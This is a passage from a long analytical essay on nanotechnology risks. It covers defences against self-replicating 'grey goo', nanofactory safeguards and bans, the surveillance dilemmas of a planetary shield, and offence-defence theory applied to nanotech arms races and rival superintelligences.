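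The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, sees almost no military or commercial value in grey goo but thinks somebody could use it for blackmail. The center also worries about irresponsible hobbyists, because computer viruses show that some people enjoy releasing things that copy themselves. The people who write viruses are often not the ones who spread them. In 2003 an Austrian programmer put a tool online that let anyone produce a malicious program by answering a few questions. It came with a warning that spreading the result was illegal.

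Defenders have advantages too. They can build and position their machines years ahead, and they usually have far more money and factories than a small group of attackers. Their machines can also be simpler, because they do not have to copy themselves or hide. It also normally takes less effort to break a complicated machine than to build one.

Freitas gives a simple condition for stopping the growth of a population of replicators:

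mass of defenders = mass of replicators × (time to find and disable one ÷ time one takes to copy itself)

If replicators copied themselves every 1,000 seconds and a defender needed ten seconds to deal with each, the defenders would have to weigh only 1 per cent as much in total as the replicators. If finding each one took ten hours, the defenders would have to weigh 36 times as much. The outcome would therefore depend mostly on finding the replicators, which is easy when they are hot and crowded together but hard when they are few and scattered.

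Freitas thinks searching everywhere for replicators would take few physical resources. Inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic machines. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and use as much power as ten large power stations produce. He also thinks defenders should find replicators while they are still multiplying, because once the machines stop copying themselves and turn to destruction, preparation is the only advantage the defenders keep in full.

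### Immune systems and epidemics

Drexler's comparison of active shields with white blood cells is encouraging, because most animals are healthy most of the time even though they are full of food for fast-breeding bacteria. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who inferred that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He also noted that immune systems use a lot of energy.

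An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so doctors can end it without finding every case. Similarly, a shield that destroyed replicators faster than they copied themselves would eventually eliminate them, even if it missed some at first.

But epidemics also slow down because people who recover are often immune, and because a virus that kills too quickly runs out of hosts. Neither limit would apply to grey goo, because a forest would not become immune to the machines that ate it, and machines that could eat many things would not depend on any one forest.

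When an animal's immune system fails and an infection kills it, others of its species usually survive, partly because their immune systems differ. There is only one biosphere, so a shield would have to work the first time. It would also have to stop replicators designed by people. A virus mutates at random, but a designer could study the shield, look for a weakness and test a replicator against a copy of it. Defenders could study the shield in the same way and, unlike evolution, could improve it everywhere as soon as they found a fault.

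White blood cells multiply when they meet an infection, but a shield that did this would itself be a dangerous replicator if it malfunctioned. Freitas therefore prefers having factories build the defenders in advance, which would be safer, although the supply could run out.

The response would also have to be much faster than today's medical responses. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days, as Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* notes, but testing it took most of a year.

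### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines, or "grey goo", had distracted people from more serious questions, such as competition between countries. He and Phoenix had just published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators.

Drexler and Phoenix propose the nanofactory as an alternative, in which no device can copy itself alone. They consider it simpler and more efficient than swarms of separate replicators, so manufacturers would have no reason to choose the dangerous swarms.

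It is very hard to imagine a nanofactory producing a free-living replicator by accident. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology lists five abilities that such a replicator would need: moving around, protecting itself from its surroundings, carrying its own blueprints, turning random chemicals into usable ones, and building. The devices in a nanofactory would only build. A factory that receives purified chemicals through a pipe could not start living on leaves by mistake. Somebody would have to add the other four abilities on purpose, and combining them all in one tiny machine would be a major engineering project.

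This is the strongest argument in the debate about grey goo, and it largely answers Drexler's own warning about accidents, but it does not show that grey goo is impossible. The Royal Society wrote in 2004 that Drexler had "retracted his position", but he had changed his mind only about the need for such replicators. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), which presents the same research as Open Philanthropy's review, reports that Drexler and Phoenix both still considered runaway replicators physically possible. Phoenix thought it likely that somebody would eventually try to make them.

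Both men expected other dangers to come first. A small group with a nanofactory could cheaply produce large numbers of more ordinary weapons without solving any of the extra problems of making grey goo, and defences designed only to detect replicators would miss these weapons.

### Locks and bans

Drexler suggests designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. A list of approved products would be much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can define "weapon" precisely enough to write the second list. An AI could use formal verification to prove that a factory's software never builds anything without approval, though people would still have to decide what to approve.

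Another safeguard is a broadcast architecture. The building machines carry no blueprints and receive each instruction from an outside computer, so they stop when the computer stops transmitting. Freitas describes this approach as inherently safe.

Both safeguards work well against accidents and casual misuse, but only in factories that have them. A group that built one factory without a lock could use it to make more. Preventing the first unlocked factory would be much easier than finding every factory descended from it.

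Some people would rather stop the research altogether. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Freitas and Merkle reply that a general ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible people who might otherwise build defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who says German missiles hit London "rather than the other way around" because a British law of 1875 banned private experiments with explosives and rockets. The example is weak, because the law did not stop the British government from developing rockets itself.

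A narrower ban is easier to justify. Freitas proposed an international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves in the open, while allowing computer simulations. Phoenix and Drexler likewise wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. If nanofactories need no such machines, a ban would cost industry almost nothing, and inspectors who found one would not have to argue about its purpose. A ban would not stop someone willing to break the law, so Freitas and Merkle combine it with monitoring and defences prepared in advance.

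### Who would control the shield

Nanotechnology is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, observes that hardly anyone has a private reason to handle uranium, so inspectors can look for it without intruding much on ordinary life. Someone could build dangerous molecular machines with general-purpose equipment in a small building, so finding them might require inspectors to watch what people make at home.

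Better sensors would help defenders. Umbrello and Baum (2018) argue in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that the technology would let small groups hide smaller arsenals, but would also let everyone else detect them. Reliable enough detection might deter some attackers. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the technology's military effects to be good for society overall, partly because few people want to destroy the world. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but one person who did want to might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

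They are less sure about surveillance, because an oppressive government could use the same sensors against its critics. Even detecting heat raises legal problems. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to scan a private home with a thermal camera. Freitas's inspection would go much further, since it would include every cell of every person on Earth.

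Joy called a planetary shield "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone deploying it. His concern was reasonable, because whoever controlled machines that could reach any place and disable what they found there could use them against people as well as replicators. Short warnings increase the danger. If defenders had only 3.5 hours, a committee would have little time to debate a response, so before any attack began, people would have to authorise the shield to act.

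The Foresight Institute has two proposals for limiting this power. The first is monitoring that reveals as little as possible. A bomb-sniffing dog reports explosives in a bag without revealing what else is inside, and encrypted sensors might do something similar. In an early attempt, William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, developed ThinThread, a system that would have kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found good reason to read it. The agency cancelled it and chose a system without those protections. Because encrypted sensors hide information, outsiders also cannot easily check whether they are secretly passing it to someone.

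The second proposal is to divide the shield among many owners whose parts monitor one another. If one part attacked people, the others together would have enough force to stop it. This would be much safer than a shield with one owner, but it would fail if most of the owners conspired or shared the same faulty software. The institute admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover", but thinks not trying would be worse.

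An aligned superintelligence could make a shield easier to build. It could act as both attacker and defender in Drexler's laboratory arms race, and check the results of monitoring without showing them to people. Umbrello and Baum report Bostrom's view that superintelligence should therefore arrive before nanotechnology. But superintelligence might also shorten the time available to prepare. The experts in GiveWell's review thought that anyone following the field closely would almost certainly foresee dangerous capabilities unless they were developed in secret, but they were judging the pace of human research. Alignment also wouldn't settle who should control the shield, since the superintelligence might faithfully serve only one government.

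Installing even a well-designed shield could start a war, because other countries might attack before it was finished for fear that it would leave them defenceless. The Foresight Institute says it has no simple answer to this problem.

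## Whether states with nanotechnology would be safer attacking or defending

A planetary shield could create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state safer makes others feel less safe, and their response may leave everyone worse off. The danger depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending.

### Offence-defence theory

The best-known statement of offence-defence theory is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He argued that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by one another's armies and have more reason to strike first. When defending is easier, a state can protect itself without being able to conquer its neighbours. Jervis thought it also matters whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so building one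 causes less alarm than buying tanks. Nanofactories would make this distinction difficult, because the same machine could quickly switch from making shelters to making missiles.

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Leaders can also misjudge how easy it is. In 1914 European governments expected attacks to succeed, but machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger, and the war became a long and bloody stalemate.

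Offense-defense theory is hard to test. Lynn-Jones uses the name for a collection of hypotheses in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, and the balance between offense and defense is difficult to measure. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance rarely changes, partly because the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, but no government has used one in war since 1945.

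Other critics doubt that easy conquest is always bad. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage, because small armies were enough to keep the peace. They did worst when offence had a moderate advantage, because they needed huge armies to deter each other and any war was large. When offence had a very large advantage, war was likely but short and less destructive. That last result may not apply to weapons that could kill millions of people in a short war.

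*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a post on LessWrong, compares fears of a badly upset balance between attack and defence to failed predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. High prices led producers to find more oil, and a dangerous new weapon likewise gives people a strong reason to pay for defences. The comparison is reassuring about weapons that spread over decades, but much less so about a war that could be over in hours, which would leave little time to build defences.

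### How the balance changes with the size of the forces

If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, many writers would call the balance 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this assumes the ratio stays the same however much both sides spend. They show that the ratio can change a great deal, which matters for nanotechnology because nanofactories could multiply everybody's forces.

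In one of their examples, an attacker can cross a border at any of ten places, and only one unit of force, say a division, can usefully fight at each. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates on as few places as possible, loses two soldiers for every defender it meets there, and breaks through with whatever force it has left.

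| Divisions on each side | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 divisions |
| 2 | 1.2 divisions |
| 3 | 1.2 divisions |
| 4 | 0.8 divisions |
| 5 or more | None |

When both armies are small, the attacker can exploit thinly defended places. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every crossing, adding more on both sides no longer helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. The pattern holds only if the number of routes is limited and the defender has an advantage at any route it covers fully. The open sea and the air above a country are much harder to cover than a border with a limited number of crossings.

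### The case for attacking

Gubrud (1997) argues in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that states with nanotechnology could not keep a stable armed peace. In the twentieth century, the supply of people limited how many weapons a country could design, build and operate. Self-copying automated factories would remove that limit. Gubrud imagines replicators that copy themselves in about 15 minutes and a country that uses up its available materials and energy within a day.

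In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer, expected slower build-ups, taking weeks or months. Vandermolen also expected design to go faster, because the process that made a prototype could make the finished weapon, so a country could start mass production as soon as a test succeeded.

*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) argues that the certainty of nuclear retaliation and countries' dependence on one another for trade have prevented a third world war. Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thinks nanofactories would weaken both. A nuclear programme needs large facilities that other countries can track, but a country with nanofactories could produce vast numbers of weapons overnight. Even if its neighbours could count its current weapons, they would not know what it would have a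 week later. Countries that made everything at home would also lose less by fighting their former trading partners.

A country that developed nanotechnology first would probably not stay ahead for long. Gubrud argues that being early is very expensive, because the last steps become easier as related research advances around the world. A government that spent enormous sums to win the race might gain a few years at most. In that time it would have to either use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up or face them later as equals. Gubrud doubts that a democracy would attack without provocation, but thinks rivals would fear an attack enough to start an arms race anyway.

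The pressure to strike first would be strongest where opposing forces mix. No border separates navies in the open ocean or satellites in orbit, so each side could place small weapons close to the other's. If weapons were spread evenly through the sea, a thousandfold increase in their number would cut the distance between neighbours to a tenth, so an attack would arrive in about a tenth of the time. An attacker could set all its weapons in advance to fire at once. The victim's weapons would have to detect the attack and pass on the order to respond, and many would be destroyed before they could.

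This is a good argument about the sea and space, where countries could agree to keep their weapons apart, but a weaker one about land, where a defender can keep most of its forces far from the border.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries start with equal factories, put everything into building more, and grow at the same rate. If one starts earlier, its advantage is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

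A state with an eight-week lead over its rival would have 256 (2⁸) times as many arms if their factories doubled every week, but only about 11 per cent more if they doubled every year.

| Time to double | Advantage from an eight-week lead | Lead needed for three times the arms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Materials or power run out first | 24 minutes |
| 1 day | Materials or power run out first | 38 hours |
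| 1 week | 256 times | 11 days |
| 1 month | 3.6 times | 7 weeks |
| 1 year | 1.11 times | 19 months |

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's force at the point of attack. Gubrud thinks an overall advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. If a rival's forces doubled every year, a government would have more than a year and a half to notice the build-up and respond before it was outnumbered three to one, but if they doubled every week, it would have only 11 days.

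MacAskill and Moorhouse describe robot-run factories that might double in number in about two and a half years. At that rate, an eight-week lead would give a state only about 4 per cent more factories than its rival. Most of the extra danger from nanotechnology therefore comes from the speed of copying rather than the quality of the weapons.

Very fast growth in weapons production could not last. American power stations produce about 490 gigawatts on average. If each kilogram of weapons took 100 megajoules to build, as Freitas assumed for replicators, all that electricity would make about 420,000 tonnes a day, roughly the weight of four large aircraft carriers. Once production reached that level, it could grow only as fast as the country added power.

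A lead is worth less once production is steady. If two countries reached the same steady output eight weeks apart, the leader would have more than three times as many arms only for the first 12 weeks after it started. It would have twice as many after 16 weeks and 18 per cent more after a year. The most dangerous period would therefore be short. But the leader might be tempted to use its advantage before it shrank, and the other country might attack before the gap grew.

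### The case for defending

Nanofactories would make sensors as cheap as weapons. Vandermolen expects countries to scatter disposable sensors over large areas, which would make it much harder to assemble an invasion force in secret. The sensors would also make it harder to hide the weapons a country keeps for retaliation. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a report by the American think tank SCSP, observes that battlefields where everyone can see everything favour defence but raise the risk of pre-emptive attack.

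Countries could protect their people too. Gubrud describes deep tunnels dug by machines, with recycled air and water, that might shelter a whole population from a limited nuclear attack. Spreading the shelters out would leave no obvious target, and building them might take only days. But a country with good shelters has less to fear from retaliation, so a rival that saw millions of people moving underground could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

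Mass production would also help defenders build interceptors, machines that destroy incoming missiles or drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defence. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, and each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, the number that get through is

A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

The next table assumes that each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time.

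| Missiles fired | Number that get through if each faces one interceptor | Interceptors needed to let only one through on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6,000,000 |

If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, larger attacks favour the attacker, because a single nuclear missile can destroy a city. But the number of interceptors needed per missile rises slowly. Even against a million missiles, the defender needs six for each one, which might be affordable if interceptors were small and cheap. This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. If the attacker found a decoy that fooled all of them, six would be no better than one. Gubrud adds that an attacker could set nuclear weapons to explode when intercepted, blasting a hole in the defences.

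Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missiles could ever form a solid wall around a target, since they would get in one another's way. Drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that building and operating a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. They estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar.

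A country that could not stop an attack could still deter one by keeping weapons that would survive it. If it had 1,000 nuclear warheads in separate places, and an attacker could destroy each with 99 per cent reliability, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 23,000. For even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each warhead could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

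This is probably the defender's best protection against an attack by another state, but the attacker might not have to destroy the warheads one at a time. Gubrud suggests that machines as small as insects could enter a country in peacetime and disable its weapons at a chosen moment. Saboteurs could also make every warhead useless at once by attacking the system that gives the order to fire. A country that feared this could hide its warheads better or build more of them. Gubrud thinks nanotechnology could raise their number into the millions, which would make it much harder to disarm a country by surprise but would also make any war far worse.

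Self-sufficiency could also reduce the reasons for war. Treder is right that trade gives countries a reason to stay on good terms, but countries have also fought over oil, land and shipping routes. A government that could make fuel from sunlight and goods from common elements would have less to gain from seizing a neighbour's mines and less to fear from a blockade. But Gubrud expects new quarrels over resources in the oceans and in space that nobody can exploit today. Agreeing beforehand on who owns them would remove one likely cause of war.

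### Attack, surprise, small groups and inspection

Jervis's offence-defence balance covered both how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defence and how much a state gains by moving first. Later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, treat these separately. For nanotechnology, it also helps to ask whether small groups could cause great harm and whether governments could check that others were keeping to an agreement. A technology can make states safer in some of these respects and less safe in others, as nuclear weapons do.

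| Question | Nuclear weapons | Weapons from nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| Is attacking cheaper than defending? | Yes, if the target is a city | Unclear, because interceptors would become cheaper too |
| Does striking first help much? | Not while some weapons would survive | Yes, where forces mix or factories double quickly |
| Could a small group cause enormous harm? | Only with great difficulty, because it needs uranium or plutonium | Yes, if it had an unrestricted factory |
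| Can governments check that others obey limits? | Fairly well | Large stockpiles could be easy to find, but small factories and designs would not |

Technology that makes defence easier can also make war more likely. Nobody can reliably defend a city against nuclear missiles, and the great powers have avoided nuclear war partly because striking first would not save the attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a nuclear power with truly effective missile defences could attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that saw such defences being built might feel pressure to strike before they were ready.

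Deterrence also works poorly on small groups, because they may have no territory to threaten and may not care whether they survive. Gubrud thinks an engineered germ that killed only certain people would be almost useless against a country whose machines did its fighting. Someone who wanted to kill civilians might still use it. Interceptors and surviving warheads would do little against that threat, but monitoring, medicine and locks on factories would help.

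How well inspectors could verify a treaty depends largely on what it forbids. Vandermolen and the Foresight Institute both think inspectors would struggle to detect secret nanotechnology research, so nobody could verify a ban on it. Poor countries would also have good reasons to break a ban, since nanofactories could provide clean water, power and housing. Countries that wanted to be able to defend themselves against a country that cheated would have to break the ban too.

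Gubrud proposes limiting weapons instead of research. The quantity of arms makes the race so dangerous, and inspectors with access to a country could see whether it was building them on a large scale. Limiting weapons is more realistic than banning research, but only if factories take weeks or months to double. If they doubled every few hours, a country could build a large arsenal within two days of breaking the treaty.

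Vandermolen prefers to remove the motive for secret research. An international organisation would develop a secure nanofactory before anyone else and give copies away, starting with the poorest countries. The factories would be designed not to make weapons and to destroy themselves if anyone tampered with them. Many governments would probably accept such a generous offer. The great powers would be less tempted, because they would also want nanotechnology for weapons.

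### Which should come first

When superintelligence and nanotechnology both seemed distant, Bostrom (2002) asked in *Existential Risks* which should arrive first. He noted that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, but that superintelligence could make nanotechnology much safer by advising governments and shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them.

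The 2003 paper repeats the argument. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology. Suppose that each carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe by itself, and that an aligned superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 64 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and 79 per cent if superintelligence does. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

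The argument supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology more strongly than it supports rushing to do so. With these numbers, rushing would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk from superintelligence to no more than about 35 per cent. If nanotechnology were still decades away, there would be no need to rush.

As of late 2026, Bostrom's preferred order looks likely to happen anyway. AI systems already do much of the work at the leading laboratories, while the most advanced mechanosynthesis has placed a few carbon atoms at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a technological explosion and see limited value in preparing for it in detail now. They still want some people to study it, because it could affect other problems, such as the balance between great powers.

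### Building defences first

Bostrom also proposed a policy called differential technological development. Governments usually cannot stop a useful technology for ever, but they can slow the dangerous parts and speed up the protective ones. For nanotechnology, this means deploying defences before many countries have the means to attack. In biology, it means more work on vaccines, drugs, protective clothing and sensors, and less on anything that would help people make biological weapons.

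The idea is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

Nanofactories make the policy harder to apply because one machine can produce both offensive and defensive weapons. People could still develop some purely protective things early, such as air filters, shelters, medicines and sensors for detecting replicators. These would save lives in a war without making it much easier to win one, although shelters for a whole population could alarm a rival.

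Bostrom considered a scenario in which a laboratory has just built the first general-purpose assembler, others are close behind, and dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a defence. He argued that responsible countries should then press the rest to accept strict controls and, as a last resort, use force against any that refused. He added that they should use no more force than necessary and might compensate the people of the country they attacked.

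That reasoning is hard to reject if the alternative is the end of life on Earth. But announcing a plan to attack is dangerous, because a government that expected to be attacked as soon as it came close to an assembler would have strong reasons to hide its research and arm itself. The countries planning to attack could also be wrong about the threat.

Drexler offers an alternative to force in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024). He expects advanced AI to let countries design and produce defensive systems very quickly and on an enormous scale. He considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy forces of similar size. If rivals agreed to build far more defences than offensive weapons, and could verify that everyone had complied, the defences would hold even where attacking was cheaper. In the missile model above, for example,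 six interceptors for every missile could make up for the attacker's advantage.

The weakness of Drexler's plan is that a country might break the agreement. If defences outnumbered offensive weapons a thousand to one, a cheating country would need ten doublings to catch up. That would take ten years if its factories doubled every year, ten weeks if they doubled every week, and two and a half hours if they doubled every 15 minutes. Other countries could build more defences as soon as they noticed, so the agreement only needs to give them enough warning. The plan could work well if factories took weeks to double, but it would need almost continuous inspection if they took hours.

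Drexler thinks governments will have to change course once nobody can predict what rivals' AI will invent or who would win a war. He doesn't ask them to change before then, but he wants detailed plans ready. He hopes that fear of losing and the prospect of great wealth for everyone will make an agreement attractive. Uncertainty makes a cautious government less willing to start a war, but Treder points out that it can also tempt a government to strike before its rival grows stronger.

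### Superintelligences that serve rival states

Several governments might each have a superintelligence aligned with that government alone, though people who argue for letting superintelligence solve these problems often imagine a single system that serves everyone. If those governments are willing to threaten each other, better advice will not necessarily stop them.

Suppose a government expects to suffer 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first, but 40 if it strikes first itself. It can expect less damage from attacking than from waiting if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will attack. If nanotechnology reduced the damage it would suffer after striking first to 10 units, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government's fear gives the other more reason to attack, and war could follow even if a superintelligence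 did the arithmetic correctly.

An adviser could suggest ways to hide or protect weapons, so that striking first gained less, and could help convince each side that the other was not about to attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine both countries' secrets, report only the agreement they reached and then forget the rest. "Treaty bots" could enforce the terms. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with these systems, and proofs about their ordinary software would not be enough. Drexler thinks that governments would not need to trust any single AI, because they could compare the work of several with different biases.

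Rival superintelligences could also make things worse, because they could design ways to evade inspections as well as better inspections, and because the advantage of being ahead could be very large. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sudden advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect a state that feared a rival's dominance to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Drexler likewise notes that if one country became confident of winning the race, a nuclear-armed opponent might see this as a reason to strike first.

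In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect a country against a rival with much better AI. The AI might find ways to track submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. Amodei therefore wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI. That lead would protect the democracies if they used it well, but it would also recreate the security dilemma because it would look threatening to the autocracies.

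Amodei's view of the threat from small groups depends on the technology. In computer security, he sees some hope that defenders with good AI could keep up with attackers. Biology favours attackers, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise testing, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Better technology might eventually change this, but until then Amodei relies mainly on preventing people from making the weapons. Free-living replicators would also spread by themselves, unlike ordinary weapons from a nanofactory.

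The best time for rival governments to reach an agreement may be before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. So the United States and China could both benefit from promising in advance to share the gains and respect each other's sovereignty. Once one had clearly won, it would have little reason to make that promise. However, the winner might also break an earlier promise if nobody could enforce it.

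### Which assumptions favour defence

Most states would be safer defending under most plausible conditions, because an attacker would have to disarm its opponent almost completely to escape retaliation. The main exceptions are cases where factories are very fast, weapons are placed close together, or one country could disable everything its rival might use to strike back.

| If this is true | What follows for states |
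|---|---|
| Factories take months or years to double | Defending is safer, because a rival's short lead is worth little |
| Factories double in days, and countries can hide them | Attacking first could look safer to each side, though both would gain from limits and inspection |
| Some nuclear weapons would survive any attack | Defending is safer, even for a country that is far behind |
| One country could disable all its rival's weapons | That country could attack at little risk, and the rival might attack early to prevent it |
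| Opposing forces share the sea or orbit | Striking first helps, unless countries agree to keep their weapons apart |
| Small groups have unrestricted factories | Deterrence fails, so states need defences and controls in place beforehand |
| One aligned superintelligence serves all countries | It could build and monitor defences for everyone, if governments accepted it |
| Rival states have equally capable aligned AIs | Defending is safer if the AIs can verify an agreement, but not necessarily otherwise |

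The early years of nanotechnology would probably be closer to the first row than the second. Gubrud expects the earliest factories to be slow and to need special facilities, purified materials and a lot of energy, all of which inspectors could look for. Governments would have their best chance to agree on limits then, before better designs shortened the doubling time. A superintelligence that improved the designs quickly could shorten this period from years to months.
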